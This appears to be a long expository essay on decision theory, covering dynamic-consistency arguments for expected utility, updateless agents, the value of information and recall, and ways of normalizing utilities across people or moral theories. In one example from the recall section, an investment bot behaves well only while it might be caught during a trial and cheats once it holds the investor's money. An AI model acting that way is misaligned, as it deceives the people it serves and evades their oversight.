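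He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strong version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two plans give the same results in some states, the choice between them depends only on the other states.

Few people want to defend a plan they can already see they will regret. But this definition of regret includes both consequentialism and consistency, because it makes what is regrettable at a later point depend only on the lotteries still available there. Someone who gives Allais's answers and keeps to her plan can deny that she has made a mistake.

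### How a plan comes apart

Suppose that before choosing, she learns that she has drawn one of the eleven special tickets. She now faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She had planned to take the certain million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. If she treats the choice as new, she must abandon one of those plans, unless she is indifferent.

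The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for much less. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, r(p) = p² gives Allais's answers.

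| When she chooses | The million | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Second problem, before the draw | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| Either problem, holding one of the eleven tickets | 1 | 1.65 |

In the first problem, she plans to take the million but prefers the gamble when the time comes. A trader can exploit this by starting her off with the gamble and charging a small fee before the draw to switch her to the million. If she then draws one of the eleven tickets, he charges another fee to switch her back. Whatever ticket she draws, she ends up poorer than if she had refused both offers.

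In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond's (1992) main objection to the rivals of expected utility is that people who use them risk revising their plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. Defenders of these rivals have three main replies.

Mark Machina holds that past risks still matter, and that she should therefore keep counting the eighty-nine tickets she might have drawn. She then compares 1 with 0.9901, as she did before the draw, and takes the million. In his best-known example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, she doesn't want to toss it again, although she still has the same options.

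Accepting this reply means giving up consistency. Two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently because of risks they ran years ago, and each has to remember those risks. Hammond would include anything that matters in the outcomes. "Got the treat after a fair toss" would then be a different outcome from "got the treat because Mother chose", and the mother would not be a counterexample to expected utility.

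But this defence makes it harder to build the trees the proof depends on. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that such arguments place the same outcome at several points in a tree, which may be impossible if an outcome includes everything the person cares about. He suggests testing decision rules on someone who cares only about money, for whom the trees make sense. If only expected utility works for her, it is plausibly the simplest general rule that gives the right results, though other rules might give the same results in her case and different ones elsewhere.

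Edward McClennen's reply is resolute choice. A resolute chooser admits that she would take the gamble if this were a fresh problem, but she takes the million because that was her plan. The trader can't exploit her if she knows about his offers in advance. She can then plan to refuse both offers, which leaves her better off than accepting both whatever ticket she draws, so any sensible ranking of whole plans puts refusing both higher. However, resolute choice requires her to act against what she would now prefer on a fresh look. Hammond objects that people making real decisions can change their minds and are seldom irrevocably committed to a plan.

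A sophisticated planner takes her future preferences as given. She foresees that she will take the gamble if she draws one of the eleven tickets, so she doesn't count "take the million" among the plans she can carry out. Her later choice doesn't surprise her, but she gets a policy worth 0.9901 when one worth 1 was available. She would pay to have someone bind her to the million, or even to not learn whether she holds one of the eleven tickets until after she has chosen. An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to avoid free information in an ordinary problem like this, where she can ignore it and receiving it changes nothing else.

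### Consistency in only one tree

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, question the third premise, that a rule must work in every tree. They require that a person's plans and later choices agree in the tree she actually faces, and that she be able to evaluate the tree backwards without considering risks she has already escaped. She must also use the same family of decision rules for whole plans as for each stage.

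One rival to expected utility, meant for people who can't settle on a single probability, can meet all these demands. It ranks each plan by its lowest expected utility under any of the probabilities they consider possible. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of a "wet" forecast is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the chance of rain after a "dry" one is between 0 and 0.2. If she follows the forecast, she gets 6 after "wet" and an expected utility of at least 8 after "dry". Working backwards, she values the plan at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. She also gets 7 if she evaluates the whole plan at once, allowing every combination of the two chances.

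The agreement depends on allowing every combination. If she allows only two combinations, one with a 0.3 chance of "wet" and a 0.2 chance of later rain, and the other with a 0.5 chance of "wet" and no later rain, the plan is worth 7.4 as a whole but still 7 when she works backwards. So she stays consistent by restricting her beliefs to fit the order of events in this tree, and the same beliefs may not keep her consistent in a tree with a different order. Sarin and Wakker find that rank-dependent rules, the family that includes Buchak's formula, are much more restricted. Under their conditions, such rules can depart from expected utility at only one stage of the tree.

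### Risk-weighted utility and counterfactual mugging

Buchak's rule can also rank policies when outcomes depend on the policy itself. In counterfactual mugging, let Z be the prize that Omega gives on heads to someone who would pay $100 on tails, and let utility be linear in money. Under expected utility, paying is worth ½Z − 50, so it is the better policy if Z is above 100. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the improvement from −100 to Z has a weight of only one quarter, so paying is worth

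−100 + ¼(Z + 100) = ¼Z − 75,

and Z has to be above 300. With a prize of $250, two people can agree that they should choose the best policy ex ante, and agree about Omega, and still disagree about whether to pay. With Nesov's prize of $10,000, both pay.

Ordinary caution about money has a much smaller effect here. Someone who starts with $1,000 and ranks policies by the expected logarithm of her wealth pays if Z is above about $111. A more sharply curved utility function could raise that figure as high as we like, but ranking by expected utility can't produce Allais's answers with any utility function. Buchak's rule can explain them.

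Changing the zero or unit of utility doesn't affect a ranking by Buchak's rule either, because the weights on the outcomes still add up to one. So the fact that utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation is no evidence that we should rank policies by expected utility.

### Choosing once, from one prior

Updateless decision theory raises a different doubt about independence. Someone who never updates chooses a single policy, once, using the probabilities she started with. Independence is a condition on how she ranks lotteries with all sorts of probabilities. She will face almost none of these lotteries, so it is unclear why the condition should apply to her.

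She can't easily appeal to Hammond, because she rejects his second premise. She pays Omega after tails, but she would refuse if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Hammond's trees also can't represent Omega, since their chance probabilities don't depend on her policy. So Dai's theory ranks policies by expected utility, but it conflicts with a premise of a leading argument for doing so.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, concludes that utility theory is a mistake. In his answer to the LessWrong question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that people stop caring about possible worlds once they observe that they aren't in them, but an updateless agent continues to care about those worlds.

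His alternative uses geometric averages. Suppose Alice and Bob, a married couple, will move to either Atlanta or Boston. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. They also have an 80 per cent chance of a job offer that would take them to California, which Bob would love. They rank policies by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which gives the same order as the product. I chose the numbers in this example.

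| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. They choose Boston when California isn't a possibility. But when they might get an offer in California, they plan to move to Atlanta if it falls through, because Bob already does so well in the worlds where the offer comes. This violates independence. But they won't pay even a penny to switch to Boston after the offer falls through, because they still give weight to the worlds where Bob got California.

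Garrabrant applies this even to a couple who never considered the possibility in advance. On this view, they should ask what they would have chosen if they had considered it. Their choice then depends on the standpoint from which they imagine choosing, and on worlds they know are not real.

Unlike expected utility, the geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero for each person's utilities, which preferences among lotteries don't supply. If we add 10 to all of Alice's utilities, Boston wins by 103.2 to 100.04 even with California in prospect. Multiplying her utilities by 10 doesn't change the ranking, so the couple don't need a common unit. Hammond argues for a sum instead. He shows that if a group's choices meet his tree conditions and match each member's interests whenever only that member is affected, then, under some further assumptions, the group must maximize the expected sum of suitably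 scaled individual welfares. On the numbers above, a couple who added their utilities would prefer Boston to Atlanta whether or not California was possible.

Dai had his own doubts about independence in 2009. He imagined that someone copies you in your sleep, and the two of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you one vaccine, and button B gives you another. Button C gives the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If exactly one of the vaccines works and you don't know which, you should press C.

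If you treat "I am the original" as an ordinary half chance, C is a mixture of A and B. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either, yet C is plainly better. Dai's explanation was that independence makes sense when only one of the possibilities will happen, whereas here both happen and you care how they combine. We can restore expected utility by letting an outcome describe what happens to both copies. C then succeeds for certain, while A and B each succeed half the time. The example shows that we have to apply independence to complete outcomes, but it doesn't show that we should drop it.

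One reply to the doubt about a single prior is that Savage's sure-thing principle doesn't need other priors, because it compares plans under the same uncertainty. According to the principle, the ranking of two results on tails shouldn't depend on what happens on heads if the result on heads is the same either way. Someone who pays Omega can accept this, since her paying changes what happens on heads, but Alice and Bob have to reject it.

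But if she chooses only once, her choice can't show whether she ranks policies by expected utility, because, as we saw in the last section, for any pure policy there is a utility function that makes it best. Expected utility restricts her choice only if she must use the same utility function in other problems, or if that function can depend only on certain things, such as money.

### Choosing a successor

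Some defenders of expected utility appeal to reflective stability, the idea that an agent that could redesign itself should choose to stay as it is. Garrabrant uses the same idea against them because he thinks agents that are stable in this sense are updateless.

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* offers a proof of the claim in its title. A leader must choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios. The leader is a consequentialist if her behaviour depends only on the list of lotteries available to her. She is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would get the same results as she would in each scenario, she chooses that candidate or one who would produce the same lottery.

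Suppose the leader would end up with lottery A in one scenario and B in another. Suppose she could instead have had A + d in the first and B − d in the second, where d moves probability from some outcomes to others. We can then build two succession problems, each with two candidates and two equally likely scenarios.

- In the first problem, one candidate gets A and B, as she would, and the other gets A and B − d.
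- In the second, the other scenario offers only B − d. One candidate gets A + d and B − d, and the other gets A and B − d, as she would.

In both problems, the first candidate produces the average of A and B, and the second produces that average minus d/2. The leader sees the same list both times, so she must choose the same lottery both times. But stability requires her to choose the first candidate in one problem and the second in the other. A stable leader therefore never passes up opposite shifts in this way, so all the shifts she passes up lie on or to one side of a flat boundary through zero. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives her utilities.

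The proof doesn't use continuity, so it establishes only a weaker form of expected utility, in which a second utility function breaks the ties left by the first, a third breaks any that remain, and so on. The walker who first minimizes her chance of a soaking has preferences of this form.

Alice and Bob fail this test. If they appoint someone to choose a city in case the job falls through, the post's criterion requires a person who would pick Boston, because they would pick Boston if the only choices were Boston and Atlanta. But they would appoint someone who picks Atlanta. They can reply that they wouldn't choose Boston either after losing the chance of California. The post assumes they would, because it makes behaviour in a scenario depend only on the lotteries available in it. Hammond's consistency premise has the same effect, so the proof gives an updateless agent no new reason to accept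 independence.

### Plans that cannot be compared

Hammond's argument also seems to show that preferences must be complete, which many philosophers doubt. Grilo concedes in a discussion of the theorem that the completeness of preferences comes almost entirely from requiring the rule to name some acceptable action. If a person finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily, we will record her as indifferent.

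Recording incomparable options as ties works for a single pair but not for three options. Suppose a charity can't compare helping two more people reach the age of sixty with teaching two more people to read, even if the first project comes with an extra $100. If we record the reading project as tied with the first project both with and without the $100, the ties aren't transitive, since the charity prefers the first project with the $100. Hammond's theorem excludes such behaviour.

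The charity might be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of permissible swaps that leaves it worse off. For example, it could start with the first project and the extra $100, then swap both for the reading project. This is permissible because the charity can't compare the two options. It could then swap the reading project for the first project without the $100, which is permissible for the same reason but leaves it $100 poorer than when it started.

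Sami Petersen answers that the charity should compare whole plans. "Swap twice" leads to something worse than "keep what you have", so the charity rules it out at the start. It may keep the first project with the $100, or swap once and stop. It never has to decide which of these is better, so its preferences stay incomplete, and it can carry out whichever plan it picks. This again means giving up Hammond's second premise, because after swapping once, the charity must refuse a second swap that it could have accepted if it had started with the reading project.

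Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without completeness, but the utility function is no longer unique, according to one answer to *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. Two functions can agree with every preference the charity has and still rank the two projects in opposite orders. Switching between such functions can therefore reverse the order of two policies, which changing the zero or unit cannot do.

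## Which comparisons of policies are meaningful

Changing the zero or unit of utility never reverses the order of two policies, but changing the zero can change the ratio of their expected utilities, so a policy with twice the expected utility of another isn't thereby twice as good. Percentage comparisons are unreliable for the same reason. "Follow the forecast", at 7.8, seems to be 30 per cent better than "always take", at 6, but if we replace each utility u with 2u + 5, the values become 20.6 and 17, and it is only about 21 per cent better.

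A statement about utilities is meaningful if replacing u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, never changes whether the statement is true. Measurement theorists call the general question of which numerical statements are meaningful the problem of meaningfulness, and *Basic Measurement Theory* has a section on it. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they allow, and Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes his entry for interval scales.

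### Testing statements about the umbrella policies

The order of the policies and the ratios of differences between their expected utilities are meaningful because they stay the same when we replace u with au + b, where a is positive. The gap between "follow the forecast" (7.8) and "never take" (6.2) is 1.6, which is eight times the gap of 0.2 between "never take" and "always take" (6). With 2u + 5 the gaps are 3.2 and 0.4, and the ratio is still eight. The b cancels when we subtract one expected utility from another, and the a cancels when we divide one difference by another.

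We can also explain the eight without mentioning utilities. It means that the walker is indifferent between "never take" and a mixed policy that follows the forecast with probability 1/9 and always takes the umbrella with probability 8/9.

| Statement | With u | With 2u + 5 | With u − 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the forecast" is better than "never take" | true | true | true |
| The gap between them is eight times the gap between "never take" and "always take" | true | true | true |
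| "Follow the forecast" is 30 per cent better than "always take" | true | false | false |
| "Never take" has positive value | true | true | false |
| Only "follow the forecast" is above 7 | true | false | false |

Statements that fail the test are often just incomplete, and become meaningful once we name the starting point. If we measure from a soaking, "follow the forecast" is 30 per cent better than "always take" on both scales, because (7.8 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 1.3 and (20.6 − 5)/(17 − 5) = 1.3. If we measure from "defy the forecast", which has a utility of 4.4 on the first scale, it is more than twice as good. To drop the starting point, we would have to argue that rational preferences include a privileged option with zero utility. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out.

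The size of a single gap also needs a unit. A difference of 1.6 between two policies is meaningful only relative to another difference, such as 16 per cent of the step from a soaking to a dry walk without the umbrella.

### Decision rules that need a zero or a unit

Ranking policies by expected utility gives the same order when the scale of utility changes, just as Coulomb's law keeps its form when physicists change the units of force, charge and distance (Falmagne and Narens, 1983). Several other decision rules lead to different choices on different scales.

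The rule of accepting anything with positive expected utility works for bets if we assign 0 to not betting, so that "positive" means "better than not betting". If the walker applied this rule to her policies, she would accept all four on her original scale, but only "follow the forecast" after we subtract 7 from her utilities. We can repair the rule by specifying what she would do otherwise and comparing each policy with that.

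Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. If "good enough" means an expected utility of at least 7, only "follow the forecast" qualifies on the original scale, but all four policies qualify when utility is rescaled to 2u + 5. We can avoid this dependence on scale by defining the cut-off as a lottery, such as a 70 per cent chance of a dry walk and a 30 per cent chance of a soaking. That lottery is worth 7 on the original scale and 19 on the new one, and only "follow the forecast" beats it on either scale.

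Geometric averages need a fixed zero even when only one person's utilities are involved. Suppose the walker raises the utility of each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A soaking has utility 0, so any policy that risks a soaking scores 0, and "always take" ranks first with 6. If we add 1 to every utility, "follow the forecast" beats "always take" by about 7.95 to 7.

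Choosing a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to e^u, requires a fixed unit for u but not a fixed zero, as we saw when the walker chose among her four policies this way.

| Rule | Needs a zero | Needs a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by expected utility | no | no |
| Accept anything above zero | yes | no |
| Take the first option above a fixed number | yes | yes |
| Rank by geometric average | yes | no |
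| Choose with probability proportional to exp(u) | no | yes |

### The value of information

If the walker never heard a forecast, her best policy would be "never take", with an expected utility of 6.2. With the forecast she can get 7.8, so hearing it is worth 1.6 to her. This difference is the usual measure of the value of information. Its sign is the same on every scale, and it is never negative for a single decision-maker in an ordinary problem, because she can ignore what she hears. Changing the unit multiplies the difference and any loss we compare it with by the same factor, so the comparison still holds. When listening made her late and lowered every utility by 1, listening was still worthwhile, since 1.6 is more than 1.

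The ratio of the two values is about 1.26, but moving the zero can change it to almost any other number. Adding 100 to every utility makes the ratio 1.015, subtracting 6 makes it 9, and subtracting 7 makes it −1.

In their 2026 paper, Berker and colleagues nevertheless define the value of information as a ratio. They take a decision tree without payoffs, consider every way of assigning it nonnegative payoffs, and use the largest ratio of the best expected payoff with the extra information to the best expected payoff without it.

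They illustrate this with a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Suppose buying a good car and declining a lemon are each worth 1, and the two mistakes are worth 0. The buyer's expected payoff is 1 with an inspection and ½ without one, whatever she does. The ratio is 2, and no other nonnegative payoffs give a higher ratio. If we add 1 to every payoff, the expected payoffs become 2 and 1½, so the ratio falls to 4/3.

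Adding a constant doesn't change the value that the definition assigns to the inspection, because that value is the maximum over all nonnegative payoffs. The maximum always comes from payoffs whose lowest value is 0. If the lowest were higher, we could subtract it from every payoff and get a ratio at least as large. So the definition in effect measures everything from the worst end point. Let m be the utility of the worst end point, V₀ the best expected utility without the information, and V₁ the best with it. The value of information is then the largest possible value of

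(V₁ − m) / (V₀ − m),

which is a ratio of differences and passes the test. For the buyer, a value of 2 means that, whatever her utilities, she can get at least half of the way from the worst outcome to her best informed policy without an inspection.

A ratio makes sense when the payoffs are unknown, because we could always multiply them by a larger number, so the largest possible difference would be infinite. But when we know the payoffs, measuring from the worst outcome makes the ratio depend on options the buyer would never choose. Suppose she could also burn her money, which would be worth −98. The ratio would fall from 2 to 99/98.5, or about 1.005, although the inspection would help her as much as before.

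### How large the ratio can be

Berker and colleagues show that the largest ratio depends on which end points conflict. For a given policy that uses the extra information, each end point it might reach can be drawn as a dot. A line joins two dots if no policy without the information could reach both, because they require different actions in situations that such a policy can't tell apart. Each dot's weight is its payoff times its probability. The informed policy collects the weight of every dot, while an uninformed policy can collect only the weights of dots with no lines between them.

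The fractional chromatic number of a picture is the largest total weight its dots can have if no set of unjoined dots weighs more than 1. The value of information is the highest value of this number for any informed policy. The car buyer's picture has two dots, "good car, buy" and "lemon, decline", which are joined, so each can have weight 1 and the total is 2.

When the decision-maker has perfect recall and the extra information is complete, so that she knows exactly where she is in the tree, the value is always a whole number, equal to the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to each other. Finding it is NP-complete, but Berker and colleagues give a method that is fast if each situation contains only a few indistinguishable points.

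The value of restoring a forgetful person's memory isn't always a whole number. For example, if the picture is a ring of five dots, any three of them include two neighbours, so we can give each dot a weight of ½, for a total of 5/2. This value is also harder to calculate, in a precise sense that assumes a standard conjecture about complexity. Even if someone gives us the right policy, checking how much it gains can be hard.

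*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a value of recall. For a game with given payoffs, this is the best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by the best without it. The paper assumes nonnegative payoffs "without loss of generality". We can make payoffs nonnegative by adding a constant to all of them, which doesn't affect which policies are best but does change the ratio. With perfect recall, the absent-minded driver would get home for certain and receive 4 instead of 4/3, so the ratio is 3. If we add 1 to every payoff, he receives 5 instead of 7/3, and the ratio is about 2.14.

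When a single decision-maker follows a best policy, forgetting can lower her expected payoff only if the problem includes chance events or absent-mindedness. Without either, she can plan a path straight to the best end point and needs no memory. If absent-mindedness is the only problem, recall can multiply her expected payoff by at most 1/p, where p is her highest chance of reaching the best end point without recall. The driver must continue once and exit once to get home, which he can do with probability at most ¼, so the limit for him is 4. Now suppose a man must choose left twice and then right twice, his memory is erased after each choice, and he gets 1 for success and 0 for anything else. His best policy succeeds with probability 1/16, and recall would multiply his expected payoff by 16, which equals the limit.

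With more than one player, the difference can be negative. In the 2024 paper, Alice can trust an investment bot with her money after a free trial. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout, because cheating might get it caught during the trial. If it can remember, it would cheat once it had her money, so Alice doesn't invest and both are worse off. The sign of this loss is the same on every utility scale.

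### Adding up two people's utilities

The walker now shares her umbrella with a companion, and the two must choose one policy together. The companion likes having an umbrella even in dry weather. His utilities are 0 for a soaking, 10 for having the umbrella and 7.5 for staying dry without it.

| Policy | Walker | Companion | Sum | Sum with his utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 6 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
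| Follow the forecast | 7.8 | 8.05 | 15.85 | 11.825 |
| Defy the forecast | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Never take | 6.2 | 4.65 | 10.85 | 8.525 |

If we add their utilities, "always take" ranks first. If we halve the companion's utilities first, which changes none of his preferences, "follow the forecast" ranks first. Adding a constant to either person's utilities doesn't change the ranking, so the two scales don't need a common zero, but they do need a common unit. "Always take" ranks first if we multiply the companion's utilities by more than about 0.92, and neither person's preferences determine what the multiplier should be.

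The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which of two moral theories is right and wants to weight them by probability. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. If we choose units so that the theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real choice, because the real world contains billions of people. If we choose units so that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every real choice instead.

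### Giving each utility function an equal say

A normalization is a rule for choosing the units. The simplest rule gives everyone's utilities the same range from best to worst. The article on statistical methods argues for equalizing their variance, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. Either rule can be applied to outcomes or to policies. The variances in the table are calculated as if all three outcomes, or all four pure policies, were equally likely.

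| What we equalize | Multiplier for the companion's utilities | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Range over outcomes | 1 | Always take |
| Variance over outcomes | 0.97 | Always take |
| Range over policies | 0.64 | Follow the forecast |
| Variance over policies | 0.61 | Follow the forecast |

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that equalizing the range is arbitrary. Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalize the gap between the best option and the average one instead. The article answers that we can judge a normalization by whether it gives each function equal influence on the decision. It rejects Sepielli's alternative because that rule treats a theory with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image, a theory with a few wonderful ones.

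Equalizing the range works badly for theories that divide everything into two classes. Suppose Sophie gives 1 per cent probability to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent to a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as those ten billion lives are on the second, so she should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Equalizing the variance gives the absolutist theory less weight, because so many of its options are far from the average.

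The main argument for equalizing variance is geometrical. We can treat a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A function that assigns the same number to every option has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. For a given list of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. This result requires straight-line distance, and the article acknowledges that another standard measure of distance supports equalizing the range by the same reasoning. The choice between variance and range therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice of distance measure, although straight-line distance is more familiar.

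We also have to decide how many decisions to normalize over. Normalizing each one separately can produce cycles. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, normalizing makes the gap in utility between them the same size for every theory, so the option that most theories rank higher wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Normalizing separately also means that no decision can matter more to one theory than to another. The article therefore favors normalizing over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she was at the outset to face them, though it notes that this is much harder in practice.

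### Normalizing over policies

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on his work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, Stuart Armstrong argues for normalizing over policies because they are what an agent actually controls. The walker's range over outcomes runs from a certain soaking to a certain dry walk, but no policy guarantees her either. If we normalize over outcomes, results that nobody can bring about, or that are extremely unlikely, can determine how much each person's preferences count.

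Armstrong finds that equalizing the range has the best formal properties. One is that duplicate policies don't affect the result. If we instead equalize the gap between the best and average policies, as he was inclined to do, "follow the forecast" wins at first. But if we list "always take" three times, because there are three equivalent ways of adopting it, the averages shift and "always take" wins. In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he still liked this method but conceded that the idea of a random policy it relies on isn't well defined.

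Variance also depends on details that neither the walker nor the companion cares about. Suppose the "wet" forecast is printed in blue or black ink with equal probability. The walker now has three situations and eight policies, and the companion's multiplier must rise from 0.61 to 0.69 to equalize the variance. The range over policies stays the same.

Equalizing the range has its own problems. If the two walkers never heard a forecast, they could choose only between "always take" and "never take". She prefers "never take" by 0.2 and he prefers "always take" by 5.35. Both gaps become 1, so the policies tie, even though her gap is only 2 per cent of the difference in utility between a soaking and her best outcome, while his is more than half of the corresponding difference. Armstrong also worries that using the worst policy as a reference point may invite extortion, since it is unclear why a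 disaster that everyone will avoid should affect the result.

People can gain by lying under any of these methods. With equal ranges over policies, the companion could make "Always take" win by claiming that a dry walk without the umbrella is worth only 3 to him, instead of 7.5.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding up utilities. As Broome states it, suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the conditions of expected-utility theory. Suppose also that the group's preferences are Paretian, meaning that the group is indifferent between two options when everyone is, and prefers one option to another if somebody prefers it and everyone else likes it at least as much. Then we can choose a utility function for each person so that the group ranks options by the sum of these utilities.

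The theorem rules out some group rankings for the two walkers. Both prefer "always take" to "defy the forecast", and both prefer "follow the forecast" to "never take", so the group must too. But the group may rank either "always take" or "follow the forecast" first. Adding the walkers' utilities gives one of these rankings if we use the companion's original utilities and the other if we halve them. We can work out a group's weights from its ranking of policies, but the theorem doesn't determine which weights a group should use if it hasn't yet decided on a ranking.

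A version of the theorem adds anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter which person gets which life. The weights must then be equal. But as *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) sets it out, this version starts from a single ranking that already compares how well off different people are, so the common unit is part of the input. The paper also shows that such a ranking determines the group's preferences under much weaker conditions than Harsanyi's, even if nobody ranks risks by expected utility.

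Broome points out that Harsanyi's conditions can all hold only if everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose two friends bet $10 on a race, each confident that their own horse will win, and each pays a $1 fee. Both prefer to bet, so a Paretian group must prefer it too, although together they are certain to lose $2. One response is to require the group to respect unanimous preferences only about final outcomes, where beliefs about the race no longer matter. Broome finds a powerful objection to this, since any outcome short of a complete history of the world leaves something uncertain, so preferences about it also depend on beliefs.

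Adding utilities also seems to rule out a kind of fairness. In Machina's example, a mother with one treat and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose one. If utilities are added, a group that is indifferent between two policies must also be indifferent between either policy and a coin toss to choose between them.

### Bargaining from a disagreement point

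John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution doesn't require a common unit of utility. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Nash showed that, under a few conditions, they should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change the gains, and doubling those utilities doubles every product, so the choice doesn't depend on the scale used for each person.

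Suppose the walkers will leave the umbrella at home if they can't agree, which gives her 6.2 and him 4.65. "Follow the forecast" then gives gains of 1.6 and 3.4, with a product of 5.44. "Always take" would leave her worse off than no agreement, so she can refuse it. No mixture of the two policies gives a higher product than following the forecast.

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If disagreement instead means staying at home, which is worth 3 to her and 7 to him, "always take" gives each of them a gain of 3, for a product of 9. "Follow the forecast" gives gains of 4.8 and 1.05, for a product of 5.04. The companion gets his favourite policy because staying at home suits him better than it suits her. Critics object that this rewards people for having good alternatives, or for being able to make disagreement painful for others, which may have nothing to do with what they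 deserve.

Armstrong describes Nash's solution as a collective normalization, because the weight it gives to each person depends on everyone's utilities. In the example where disagreement means leaving the umbrella at home, it picks the same policy as maximizing the walker's utility plus 0.47 times the companion's. In the example where disagreement means staying at home, the multiplier is 1.

A group that uses Nash's product doesn't rank policies by expected utility. Suppose that if the two people disagree, they are certain to get soaked, which is worth 0 to both. The product is 60 for "always take", 62.79 for "follow the forecast", and about 62.83 for a mixed policy that follows the forecast with probability 0.9 and always takes the umbrella with probability 0.1. The group therefore strictly prefers the mixture to either policy alone, which violates Harsanyi's conditions.

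Nash's method is also hard to apply to one person who is unsure of her own utility function. As *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* notes, she doesn't need to worry about extortion, since she is bargaining only with herself. But for the same reason, her situation doesn't determine what would happen if bargaining between her two utility functions failed, so she would have to choose the disagreement point as arbitrarily as she would have chosen the unit.
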